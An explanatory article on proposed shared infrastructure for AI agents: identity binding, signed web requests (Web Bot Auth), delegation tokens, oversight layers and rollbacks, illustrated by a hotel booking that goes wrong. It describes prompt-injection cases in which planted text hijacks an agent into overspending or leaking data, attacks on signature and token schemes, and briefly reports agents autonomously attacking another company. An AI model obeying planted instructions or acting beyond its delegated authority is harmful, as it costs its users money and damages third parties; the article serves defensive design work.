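# Agent infrastructure: shared systems for identifying AI agents, dealing with them and undoing their harm

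## What agent infrastructure is and why it has been proposed

Agent infrastructure consists of technical systems and shared protocols outside an AI agent that shape its dealings with others and the effects of its actions. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions in the world, such as purchases or code changes, with limited step-by-step direction. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) proposed the concept in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* by analogy with the internet, where shoppers can pay safely because browsers and websites share HTTPS, a protocol that encrypts the data they exchange. They argue that agents will need similar shared infrastructure.

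The definition covers only systems "external" to agents, so it excludes the memory and rented computers that keep an agent running. Laws do not count either, although infrastructure can make them easier to apply. Many of the examples are ordinary. *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, a later essay by the paper's lead author, Alan Chan, lists permissions to spend up to a set amount, undo functions, and protocols that agents use to identify themselves.

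Most work on making agents safe changes the agent itself. Developers train it to follow instructions, prompt it with rules, or filter the data it learns from. Chan and colleagues call these system-level interventions and compare them to driver training, while infrastructure corresponds to traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras. Roads use both, and Chan and colleagues do not propose choosing between them for agents. Infrastructure can affect agents however well they were trained, just as a roundabout slows both good and bad drivers, and the people who build it do not need access to the developers' training process.

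### The parties and the agent instance

Four parties are involved in almost every case. The user is the person or organisation an agent acts for. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent. The model developer trained the agent's AI model. The counterparty is whoever the agent deals with, such as a website, a bank, a public office, a person or another agent.

One company often fills two of these roles. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for example, each train models and run agents on them. A user who runs an agent on a home computer is also its operator. The chain can also be longer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes one company running a system for another, which modifies it and serves it to its own customers. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), adds platform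 providers, app developers and tool suppliers. Each additional party can plausibly blame another when something goes wrong.

The word "agent" is ambiguous because one product name covers many separate sessions. The more specific term "agent instance" means one agent as set up for a particular user, with its own interaction history, memory and tools. Chan and colleagues compare an instance to a process on a computer, where the operating system gives every running program a number, even if ten of them are copies of the same program. Two instances of one model can behave quite differently because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one of them. A website that wants to block the hijacked instance must be able to distinguish it from the others.

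It isn't always clear what counts as one instance. In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues count a chat session as an instance, but asking the chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new one. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) point out that people can also copy agents, split them into separate versions or merge them, so any scheme for naming instances has to handle these changes, as well as lifespans from 20 milliseconds to 20 years.

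### Three functions, nine kinds

Chan and colleagues sort agent infrastructure by what it does. Attribution infrastructure ties actions and other information to particular agents, users or other parties. Interaction infrastructure shapes how agents deal with their counterparties. Response infrastructure detects and remedies harmful actions. They list nine kinds of system under these headings and describe the list as incomplete.

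| Function | Kind | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Checks the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions, not necessarily in public |
| Attribution | Certification | Lets someone make, check and withdraw claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use |
| Attribution | Agent IDs | Give each instance an identifier and attach useful information to it |
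| Interaction | Agent channels | Keep agents' traffic to a service apart from other traffic |
| Interaction | Oversight layers | Watch an agent at work and let someone step in |
| Interaction | Inter-agent communication | Provides the rules and systems by which agents exchange messages |
| Interaction | Commitment devices | Hold agents to what they have agreed |
| Response | Incident reporting | Collects reports of harmful events and passes them to people who can act |
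| Response | Rollbacks | Void or undo what an agent has done |

An oversight layer has a monitor, which detects that an agent needs outside help or correction, and an interface through which a person or a trusted automated system can supply information or reject an action. Banks already do something similar when they freeze an account after unusual transactions. An oversight layer is weakest where it relies on human attention, because people who receive too many warnings stop reading them. Chan and colleagues note that people also tend to trust automated systems without checking them.

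Commitment devices help when two parties would both gain from a deal but might not make it because neither can credibly promise to keep its side. Escrow solves this by having a third party hold the money until both have done their part. Kickstarter solves a version of it by collecting pledges only if enough people pledge. For agents, Chan and colleagues think the more promising route in the short term is software such as smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that pay out when set conditions hold. They note that many agreements depend on facts in the physical world, such as the condition of a building, and that a smart contract can use those facts only through a reliable digital source. If a commitment device works by altering the agent so that it will keep a promise, the user can defeat the device by switching the agent off.

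### Why a well-trained agent does not reassure a stranger

One reason to build agent infrastructure, rather than only better agents, is that training fails in practice. In *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, a talk to alignment researchers, Chan gave two reasons to expect this: agents meet situations their training did not cover, and competing companies may release them before they are safe enough. He presented changes to the agents' environment as a backup plan, with alignment still necessary.

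Prompt injection is the clearest example of such failure. An attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a user who asks for help finding an apartment and an attacker whose listing contains instructions to choose it regardless of what the user wanted. Agents are vulnerable because the user's request and the web page both reach the model as text, and the model has to determine which to follow.

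Prompt injection attacks have become subtler. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email, made to look like routine office business, which told an assistant that it had full authorisation to submit an employee's details to an outside address. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request. Filters that scan incoming text for malicious commands usually miss such attacks because they would have to recognise a lie. Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) reports that OpenAI has also said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

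In November 2025, OpenAI had not yet seen significant use of the technique by attackers. By April 2026, AI News (2026) was reporting that Google researchers had searched a public archive of billions of web pages and found a growing number with hidden instructions for AI agents. OpenAI now recommends limiting what a manipulated agent can do, much as a shop caps the refunds a customer service worker can give. OpenAI, a model developer, has thus independently reached much of the case for agent infrastructure.

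Chan and colleagues argue that even if training worked perfectly, a business dealing with an agent would still have a problem. A business that receives a request from an unknown agent cannot inspect how it was trained. The operator may claim that the agent is safe, but the business has little means of checking, because evaluating AI systems is hard even for specialists. A name attached to the request proves nothing either, since any attacker can copy a name, as Chan and colleagues note in their 2024 paper. And if the deal goes wrong, the agent is not a legal entity that can be held responsible. The business wants a person or company behind the agent and some way of reaching them. Similarly, passengers get into a stranger's car because the ride service has checked who the driver is.

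Even a cooperative operator may be hard to reach in time. When OpenAI agents autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face contained the attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in the test that had produced it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) concludes that evidence is generally split between the victim, which has a record of what the agent did, and the operator, whose logs show which account ran it, with no efficient way to connect the two. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that a firm running every agent in a system can control the whole system, but no longer can once its agents interact with another firm's.

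Infrastructure also gives those who deal with agents some power to prevent misuse. An agent can only run a scam if somebody deals with it, so Chan argues that a scammer's agent has no effect if platforms turn away agents without a valid ID. This works only to the extent that platforms can tell agents from people, and he treats enforcement as an open question.

Agent infrastructure faces fair objections. Human attackers hide behind the internet too, as *Who Owns This Agent?* concedes, so the case for new infrastructure rests on the speed and reach of agents and on harm that no operator intended. Trust is also sometimes unnecessary, since a company that receives code from an unknown agent can test it. And certification can mislead. Chan and colleagues themselves cite TRUSTe, a firm that certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them; a 2009 study found that sites with its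 seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Attribution is less vulnerable to this problem, because knowing whom to sue does not depend on anyone having judged the agent correctly.

It is easier to explain the argument for agent infrastructure than to measure how urgently it is needed. Hadfield and colleagues cite a July 2026 report from Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic. According to the report, more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, and requests from AI agents have risen by over 1,700%. Agents are clearly becoming more common, but the first figure presumably includes search crawlers and simple scripts, and the second means little without a starting level.

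### What the proposal leaves open

Chan and colleagues do not say which of the nine kinds to build first, but they offer some considerations. The most useful is how much each kind depends on adoption by others. A communication protocol is useless unless both sides use it, and an agent ID does not help a website that cannot recognise it. They argue that oversight layers and rollbacks help immediately, even if few others adopt them.

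That sorts only four of the nine kinds, and even those four do not fit quite neatly. For example, restoring a deleted file on the user's own computer needs nobody else's consent, but undoing a purchase needs the seller's or the bank's.

Commitment devices can wait until agents are able to negotiate complex agreements. Priorities also depend on the danger being addressed. Oversight layers and rollbacks suit misuse and malfunction, while communication protocols and commitment devices suit failures of cooperation. None of these tools settles policy questions, such as whether a company is liable for an action that a system has linked to it.

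### Keys, signatures, certificates and tokens

Much of the infrastructure relies on a few tools that already secure the web. The first is a pair of keys, which are two very large, mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

The owner can use the private key to produce a digital signature, a string of characters computed from the key and a particular message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if the message has changed at all. Web Bot Auth, a scheme in which operators sign their agents' web requests, uses digital signatures. So do mandates, which are signed records of what a user allowed an agent to buy.

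A signature does not show who owns the key that made it. A certificate is a statement, signed by a trusted third party called a certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a given name. A browser checks one whenever it opens an HTTPS page. This confirms the site's domain name but not that the owner is honest. A certificate is one kind of credential, which is any digitally signed statement about its holder that others can check.

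The 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues distinguishes three attacks on agent IDs. Someone may alter an ID on its way to the counterparty, which an encrypted connection prevents. Someone may forge an ID in another's name, which a signature prevents. Someone may also attach a genuine ID to a different agent, and preventing this requires a further link between the ID and the particular agent's output. Signatures also don't protect against prompt injection, because an agent under its influence can still send requests with valid signatures.

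An access token, by contrast, carries permission. OAuth, the standard behind many "allow this app to see your calendar" screens, works roughly as follows. The user logs in to a service and approves a list of permissions for an app. The service then gives the app a token to present with each request, so the app never needs the user's password. The service can let the token expire or cancel it. The common form of token works for whoever holds it, like a hotel key card. Chan and colleagues add that a token belongs to one service, so it cannot connect an agent's activity across several counterparties or tie a helper agent to the agent that created it. The permissions are also usually fixed in advance, which IMDA regards as a poor fit for agents whose tasks and risks change as they work.

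### A hotel booking that goes wrong

Ana asks an AI agent that a company hosts for her to book a refundable hotel room for at most $400. The agent compares rooms on a booking site, where someone has planted instructions in one listing page for AI agents to book that room regardless of the user's conditions. Ordinary visitors can't see these instructions. The agent books the room, which costs $640 and is non-refundable. Some agents, including OpenAI's, pause for confirmation before completing a purchase, but in this example no such pause stops the booking.

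Ana is the user, the hosting company is the operator, and another company may have developed the model. The booking site and the hotel are counterparties. The hotel may have planted the text, or a stranger may have left it in a review. Ana never agreed to $640, but the hotel received what looked like an ordinary booking and set a room aside for her.

- Who sent the request? The hotel may not know that an agent made the booking, let alone whose agent it was.
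- What did Ana allow? Her price limit and her condition about refunds may exist only in her conversation with the agent, where neither the hotel nor her bank can see them.
- Who pays the $640, or the $240 above her limit?
- What can anyone still undo, and until when?
- If Ana, the operator and the hotel disagree, who decides, and on what evidence?

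## How a website can verify which service sent an agent

In the hotel example, the booking site first needs to know who sent the request. The two signals websites have traditionally relied on for this don't work well for AI agents. They are the user-agent string, a line of text in each request that names the software making it, and the IP address the request came from.

The sender writes the user-agent string, so anyone can copy a well-known agent's string. Honest operators may also prefer a string that doesn't identify their agent. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) notes that an agent may run an ordinary browser and present itself as that browser so that pages display properly.

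*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) measured how AI services identify themselves when they look up pages for users. The researchers asked the services about pages on their own websites and tagged every URL to show which service sent each request, whatever name it carried. OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems used their own names. xAI's identified itself as ordinary browsers, and its requests came from more than a thousand networks. Only 38 of the 100 xAI requests the researchers checked by hand came from hosting companies, so a site that blocked data centres would have missed most of them.

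Some operators publish the IP addresses they use. OpenAI still documents its search crawler by user-agent string and published address ranges. *Explaining verified bot* (Rijo, 2026) lists signatures and DNS (the system that links domain names to addresses) as other ways to confirm an operator. In the DNS check, a site looks up which domain an address belongs to and confirms that the domain points back to the same address.

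IP addresses are a poor fit for identifying agents because many agents run on rented cloud computers. The cloud provider owns the addresses, shares them among customers and reassigns them. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from a previous owner. An operator could instead use passwords, but it would have to agree on one with every website its agents might visit.

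### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth lets an operator sign its agents' requests instead. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group for it that October. On 1 September 2026 the group adopted a draft by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google. The draft is unfinished, but several companies already use the protocol. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard from February 2024 for signing web requests.

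The process has four steps:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a directory, which is a small file at a fixed place on its domain.
2. The agent signs its request with the private key and includes the URL where the site can find the directory.
3. The site fetches the directory, unless it already has a recent copy, and uses the public key to check the signature.
4. The site applies its own policy. It might admit the agent, limit how many requests it can make, or block it.

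Many sites leave the third step to a company that handles their traffic. Akamai, for example, fetches the directory and checks the signature on its own servers. Each customer then decides whether to allow, delay, challenge or block the request.

Suppose that the company running Ana's agent uses the domain agents.example and the booking site uses booking.example. With made-up values and the long ones shortened, a signed booking request could look like this:

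```
POST /rooms/418/reserve HTTP/1.1
Host: booking.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
                 "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1796083200;
                 expires=1796083260;
                 keyid="q3Vt...9xA";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:k8Jd...Qw==:
```

The first two lines are part of any web request. Web Bot Auth adds three headers:

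- `Signature-Agent` contains the URL that leads to the operator's keys.
- `Signature-Input` lists the parts of the request that the agent signed and the details needed to check the signature.
- `Signature` contains the signature itself.

The label `sig1` links the three headers, because a request can carry several signatures. If Ana's operator rented a browser from another company, both companies could sign the request. The browser company's signature would show that the company forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the forwarding.

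The signature protects only the parts in brackets after `Signature-Input`, which are called the covered components. Here they are the domain of the booking site (`@authority`), the type of request, the path of the page and the `Signature-Agent` header. The draft requires only the `Signature-Agent` header and either the site's domain or the full address of the page.

None of these components covers the body of the request, where a booking form would normally put the dates and the price. To protect the body, the agent must add a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the body, and sign that too. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only read pages. An agent that makes purchases should include the signed digest.

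The remaining values are required. `created` and `expires` are the times when the signature starts and stops being valid, in seconds since the start of 1970. This signature is valid for one minute from midnight UTC on 1 December 2026. The site uses `keyid`, a fingerprint of the public key, to find the key in the directory. `tag` marks the signature as belonging to Web Bot Auth.

The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Rijo reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute. In August 2025 the software developer Simon Willison captured a request from ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's browsing agent. The signature was valid for an hour and covered the same four components as the example above.

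### Looking up the key

The site must look up the URL and the key together. If it searched by key alone, an attacker could impersonate any operator. The attacker would first publish a key at attacker.example and send the booking site a properly signed request, so that the site stored the key. The attacker would then sign a second request with the same key but put agents.example in the `Signature-Agent` header. The site would find the stored key, verify the signature and attribute the request to Ana's operator. The operator could not detect or prevent this, because the site would never fetch the operator's directory.

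A participant in the working group's November 2025 meeting raised a related concern that anyone can host someone else's public key at their own URL, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). Copying a public key does not let the copier sign anything. The copier also cannot insert its own URL into someone else's request, because the signature covers the header that contains the URL. The September draft also recommends that operators sign the directory with each key in it, which distinguishes the key holders' own directory from a copy.

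Fetching the directory is risky because the sender chooses the URL. An attacker can try to make the site's servers contact a machine on the site's internal network or download an enormous file. Meunier and Major recommend that sites refuse private addresses and limit the size and duration of each fetch.

The check can have three results. A request is "verified" if the signature and key are valid, and "invalid" if the check fails. It is "unverified" if the site cannot get enough information, for instance because the directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise against treating unverified requests as either trusted or fraudulent, and recommend that sites use their existing methods instead.

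Checking a signature also takes time. For requests where speed matters, Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* suggests that a site respond first, check the signature afterwards and penalise the sender's future requests if necessary. That is reasonable for a page of hotel reviews but not for a reservation, which the site would have to cancel if the check failed.

### What a valid signature proves

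A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at the stated URL signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major specify that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether the request is authorised.

The check links a request to a URL, but the site has to learn from elsewhere who controls that URL. This is easy for chatgpt.com. For an unfamiliar domain such as agents.example, the site learns only that it is dealing with the same party as last time, which still lets it build a record of how agents from that URL behave.

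The second limit applies to Ana's $640 booking. Her hijacked agent would still have signed it with its operator's genuine key, so the signature could have helped the booking site find the operator but could not have prevented the mistake. The hotel would have learned who the operator was only if the booking site had told it.

The third limit is that the signed request doesn't include Ana's price ceiling or refund condition. The draft explicitly excludes permission and delegation from its scope.

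A signature also may not distinguish one agent instance from another, because every user's agent can sign as the same service. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes servers that see the intermediary but not the user. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a "Hashed User ID" now lets sites act against one account behind a shared agent.

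Web Bot Auth lets operators who adopt it prove which service their agents belong to, but a website cannot use it to separate agents from people. Most web requests have no signature, and an unsigned request could come from a person, a simple script or an agent whose operator has not adopted the protocol.

### Replay, stolen keys and abandoned URLs

Anyone who obtains a copy of a signed request can replay it, or send it again, until the signature expires. Encryption hides requests from outsiders on the network, but copies can still leak, for example from a server's logs. The covered components determine what an attacker can do with a copy. If the agent signed only the booking site's domain and the `Signature-Agent` header, an attacker could attach the signature to any request to that site, including one for a different booking. If the agent also signed the path and a digest of the body, the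 attacker could only repeat the original booking. Since the signature always covers the site's domain, a dishonest site cannot use it to impersonate the agent at other sites.

A site can block copies of a request by requiring a nonce, a value that the agent uses only once, and rejecting any nonce it has already seen. The request that Willison captured included one. The site must keep a record of these nonces, and a large service must share that record among all the servers that might receive a copy. According to Rijo, Cloudflare does not run this check, which is why it recommends such short validity periods.

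Operators also need to replace their keys from time to time. They publish the new key alongside the old one and later remove the old one. The URL stays the same, so sites that recognised the agent before still recognise it.

A stolen key is harder to deal with, because the thief can sign new requests in the operator's name and the draft provides no way to revoke the key. The operator can only remove the key from its directory and wait for each site to refresh its stored copy. The draft's sample directory allows sites to keep a copy for 24 hours, so a thief could keep impersonating the operator for up to a day after the operator removed the key.

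If many sites block agents.example, its operator can also abandon that URL, register another domain and publish new keys. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. Web Bot Auth therefore supports lists of welcome agents much better than lists of banned ones, because an operator can escape a ban for the price of a domain but can't take a good reputation to its new URL.

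### Operators that sign and services that verify

OpenAI, an early adopter, began signing its agent's requests on 25 July 2025, according to DataDome, which detects bots for websites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* now states that each request from that product's cloud browser carries the three headers and names chatgpt.com. The page shows the URL in an older format without a label. The protocol has changed while companies have been using it, and the current draft lets sites accept that format but no longer lets agents send it.

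Google is more cautious. It calls its use of Web Bot Auth experimental and signs only some requests from Google-Agent, the name its web-browsing agents use. It signs them as agent.bot.goog and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses, DNS and user-agent strings as well. Google's *Changelog* shows that it added Google-Agent to its documentation on 20 March 2026 and instructions for Web Bot Auth on 4 May.

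Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta has been signing some requests since about 12 October 2026, though it has not announced this. The evidence comes from Jérôme Segura, a researcher at DataDome, who saw signatures from Meta's personal agent Muse and its crawler Meta-WebIndexer. On 31 October, Meta's documentation for website owners still described only verification by IP address.

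Companies that provide browsers for other people's agents also sign their requests. Cloudflare does this for its Browser Rendering product. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs its browser traffic with the service's own key, and Amazon plans separate keys for customers. Until customers have their own keys, a site can tell that a request came through Amazon's service but not which customer's agent sent it.

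OpenAI says that Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel automatically verify its cloud browser's signatures. DataDome also verifies signatures, including those from AgentCore. Rijo lists the shopping platform Shopify as another supporter of the protocol, and Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes on it.

Cloudflare combines verification with an approval process. It began accepting signatures for its existing "verified bots" programme in July 2025 and added a separate category, "signed agents", that August. The categories differ in who directs the traffic. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that its URL Scanner qualifies as a verified bot because Cloudflare directs the scanner's traffic and gives it a distinct signature, but that Browser Rendering, which the scanner runs on, does not qualify. Operators apply for either category through a form, a process Agent Community criticises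 as centralised.

Cloudflare's public directory also gives site owners some information that a signature lacks. Its entry *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* names OpenAI as the operator, gives the URL of its keys and notes that end users can control the agent. A site that relies on such an entry trusts Cloudflare's review as well as the signature.

There is no good figure for how much agent traffic is signed. Google does not say what share of its agent traffic carries a signature. Segura called the number of signed requests from Meta "relatively small", without giving a percentage, and said DataDome still needs other detection methods for the rest. HUMAN Security's *ChatGPT Agent* calls OpenAI's agent "one of the few" automated clients that identify themselves cryptographically. A booking site that blocked every unsigned request would therefore lose some genuine agents from Google and Meta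 and most of its human customers.

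## How authority passes from a user to an agent and onward

Web Bot Auth lets a hotel find out which service sent an agent, but not what Ana allowed the agent to do. For the hotel to check that, the agent needs to carry a verifiable record of her permission. Delegation is a user's grant of limited authority to an agent, which may pass part of that authority on to other agents. Each additional agent makes the grant harder to check, because the hotel deals only with the last one.

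### Extending OAuth and OpenID Connect to agents

OAuth already handles the simple case of one app using one service. OpenID Connect adds login. An identity provider, the company that checks who the user is, issues an ID token with information about the user, and other sites rely on that token instead of keeping their own passwords.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes extending OpenID Connect's ID tokens to cover AI agents and building on OAuth to let users delegate authority to them. The main advantage is that much of the web already runs these protocols. The paper also considers User-Managed Access, an extension of OAuth that would let a user with several agents set rules on one server, which would pass them to all the agents.

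The agent IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 could contain a delegation credential. The hotel could then find in one place which instance it was dealing with, who ran it and what the user had allowed. Companies are starting to sell related products. In August, Cloudflare (2026) announced wallets that will give agents a way to pay and a verifiable identity.

"Agent identity" can mean several things, though. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the agent set up with particular instructions and tools, the running process, and the authority that someone has delegated. A cloud company can prove that a particular process is running on its servers, but the hotel can't learn Ana's price limit from that proof.

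Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles a single delegation well but cannot chain several. Suppose Ana's agent hires a booking agent from another company. Only the server that issued the original token can issue one with fewer permissions, so Ana's agent would have to ask that server for a token to give the booking agent. A hotel that has no arrangement with that server could not check the new token.

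### Tokens that agents can only narrow

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which is meant for longer chains of delegation. The user's system creates a token and signs its first block. An agent that passes on part of the job adds a block naming the recipient and setting out what the recipient may do, and signs that block with its own key. The earlier blocks stay in the token. An agent can add restrictions without contacting the issuer, but the token fails verification if a later block grants more than an earlier one.

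In this version of the hotel example, Ana's agent has found a refundable room for $380. It hires a booking sub-agent, which another company runs at stays.example, to reserve the room directly with the hotel. Ana's identity provider, login.example, knows who she is, but the hotel sees only an account number. Simplified and with made-up values, the token that reaches the hotel looks like this:

```
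Block 0   signed by login.example/u7301   (for Ana)
  to:             agents.example/a52      (Ana's agent)
  permissions:    search-rooms, book-room, read-calendar
  budget:         40000 cents
  onward grants:  1
  expires:        12:30

Block 1   signed by agents.example/a52
  to:             stays.example/b9        (booking sub-agent)
  permissions:    book-room
  budget:         38000 cents
  context:        "reserve refundable room, 12-14 December"
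  expires:        12:15
```

The sub-agent has no permission to read Ana's calendar or to hire another agent, and its authority ends at 12:15. Before it accepts the booking, the hotel's software does the following:

1. It fetches the public key for account u7301 from login.example and checks the signature on Block 0.
2. It checks the signature on Block 1 and confirms that Block 1 grants nothing beyond Block 0.
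3. It confirms that the permissions include booking a room, that the chain is no longer than Ana allowed, that the token has not expired and that the context field is not empty.

This would have helped with the $640 booking. If planted text hijacks Ana's agent, the agent can still ask for the expensive room, but it cannot write a valid block with a budget above $400.

The hotel must still compare its price with the budget. AIP's verifier checks only that the budget is not negative, and it does not add up spending. So Ana's agent could hire three sub-agents with budgets of $380 each, and all three could book a room with a valid token. Prakash leaves tracking total spending to the software that runs the agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system, Bounded Agents, that tracks shared budgets and past actions, but its guarantee assumes the system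 approves actions one at a time.

Ana's refund condition has even less protection. The word "refundable" appears only in the context field, where any text passes the check. AIP's simplest set of rules covers tools, budgets, chain length and expiry times. A richer set can express other conditions, but Ana's side and the hotel would have to agree on how to describe a refundable room. Purchase mandates are a separate attempt to record such terms.

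A valid chain also doesn't protect Ana from a bad choice within her limits, such as a terrible room for $380. Someone who copies the token can use it until it expires, unless the connection or a nonce prevents its reuse.

### Cancelling a grant

Suppose Ana's trip is cancelled at 12:05 and she tells her agent to stop. The agent might not tell the sub-agent in time. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can keep working after its parent's plan has changed.

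The hotel won't know either, because it checks the token on its own computers and contacts login.example only for a public key. The token therefore remains valid until 12:15. Prakash prefers tokens that last less than an hour to a system for cancelling them. An agent's published identity document may point to a list of revoked keys, but AIP's reference software doesn't enforce checking that list.

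To make cancellation reach the last hop, login.example could publish a notice that it had cancelled Block 0, and the hotel could check for such notices before confirming a booking. Every token derived from Ana's grant contains Block 0, so she would not need to know which sub-agents her agent had hired. The hotel would have to make an extra request for each booking, and it would need a rule for when login.example is offline. That seems acceptable for a hotel reservation but would be a nuisance for an agent making thousands of small lookups.

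Revoking authority is harder when a sub-agent works for several customers. VERA, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, treats grants as a network and cancels individual links. The booking agent would lose the authority it received through Ana's agent but keep any access it still had through another valid path. If the sub-agent had already booked the room at 12:04, cancelling its authority would not undo the booking, and Ana would need a way to reverse it.

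### Speed and resistance to attack

The cryptography adds little data or delay. In Prakash's tests, each hand-over added 340 to 380 bytes to the token. With five hand-overs, the token was still under 2.5 kilobytes and took less than a millisecond to verify.

Prakash also timed a complete task in which one agent delegated to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Over ten runs, the task took an average of 2,749 milliseconds, of which AIP accounted for 2.35, or less than 0.1%. Generating the model's answers took nearly all the rest. These tests ran on a single machine, so they leave out network delays, such as the time a hotel would need to fetch a key from another company.

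For the security test, Prakash tried six attacks 100 times each:

| Attack | AIP | Ordinary signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool outside the permissions | Rejected | Rejected |
| Presenting an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Signing with the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Altering the token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegating more times than allowed | Rejected | Accepted |
| Leaving the context field empty | Rejected | Accepted |

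AIP rejected all 600 attempts, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because repeating an attack 100 times against fixed rules shows little more than trying it once. The two attacks that only AIP stopped broke rules that ordinary tokens do not have, and an agent could satisfy the context rule with one meaningless word. The test shows that the software enforces its own rules, but it did not cover agents that misuse permissions they really have, colluding agents, or thieves with a stolen private key. Prakash acknowledges that AIP does not prevent these, and he has not yet compared AIP with a working OAuth system.

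### Whether the chain leads to a responsible person

Otsuka and colleagues identify five gaps that they think no current technology or regulation closes. One is recursive delegation, in which an agent delegates to another agent, which then delegates again. They trace the central accountability problem to the lack of a deployed standard for verifying a delegation chain with several steps.

The link to Ana can easily disappear. If each agent exchanges its token for a new one, the hotel may receive a token that names only stays.example. OAuth-style tokens can carry an "actor" field, which Otsuka and colleagues count among the ways to trace authority back to a person or organisation. Prakash's claim that OAuth's token exchange leaves no record of the original chain therefore seems too strong. But the field is of little use to a hotel without a common way to check it.

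As specified, newer protocols solve much of this. AIP preserves each hand-over and its limits. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of OpenID Connect, requires services to validate the whole chain and forbids agents from passing on more authority than they have. It also requires explicit consent from whoever delegates, recommends time limits and calls revocation "essential".

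A complete chain may still not lead to anyone who can be held responsible for the booking. AIP allows either a person or a system to sign Block 0. In the example, login.example had checked Ana's identity, but her agent's operator could have signed Block 0 in its own name, and the token would have passed the same checks. AIP identifies the signer by a domain name or a bare public key, and neither establishes a legal identity. The hotel therefore also needs identity binding from a provider it has reason to trust.

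The chain also omits any hand-over that an agent chooses not to record. If the booking agent gives the work to another agent without recording the hand-over, and forwards the resulting request as its own, the hotel sees two blocks and a valid token. The hotel can still hold stays.example to account for what its agent sent, which may be enough in practice.

Adoption is the larger obstacle. Prakash has not tested AIP in a production system, and many services have lacked much simpler protections. He cites a 2025 scan by Knostic, which found no authentication on any of about 2,000 servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP now includes OAuth as an option, and Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes six refinements to how the July 2026 version uses OAuth and OpenID Connect. In November, Zhou and Zhang still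 described permissions as coarse in both MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents.

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that engineering alone cannot close the gap. They are probably too pessimistic about recording and narrowing a grant, which AIP can already do. They are more convincing about responsibility because, by their account, no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents. A hotel with a perfect record of the chain might therefore still not know which party has to pay.

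### Cloudflare's proposals for shared agents

*Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*, which Bryan Becker of Cloudflare published on 5 November 2026, describes the problem from the website's side. It covers agents that run on remote computers, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, and treats those on a user's own machine separately. According to Rijo, it lists 14 problems that agents create for websites, including disputed purchases, abused passwords and articles that agents read without anyone seeing the ads.

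Becker bases his proposals on what he calls the Intermediation Principle, that putting an agent between a user and a site should not change their business relationship or anyone's security responsibilities. A site should be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" the user as if that person had visited directly. It should also be able to identify the agent and its operator and hold them to account, because agents, unlike people, can work around the clock and in parallel.

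Sites have been able to block intermediaries, such as VPNs, and ask users to switch them off. Becker argues that this will stop working once most traffic comes through agents, but he doesn't say how much does now or when most of it will.

The post also sets out a four-level scale of user identity. Levels make sense because sites need to know different amounts about their visitors. Ana shouldn't have to identify herself to read about a hotel, but the hotel has good reason to ask who she is when she reserves a room.

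Cloudflare already offers a hashed user ID that helps sites block abusive users. If someone uses the same agent service as Ana to make hundreds of fake bookings, the booking site can block that account without blocking Ana. Cloudflare computes the ID from the person's username with a cryptographic hash, a function whose output is hard to turn back into the input. Each domain gets a different ID for the same user, so two sites cannot simply compare IDs to track that user.

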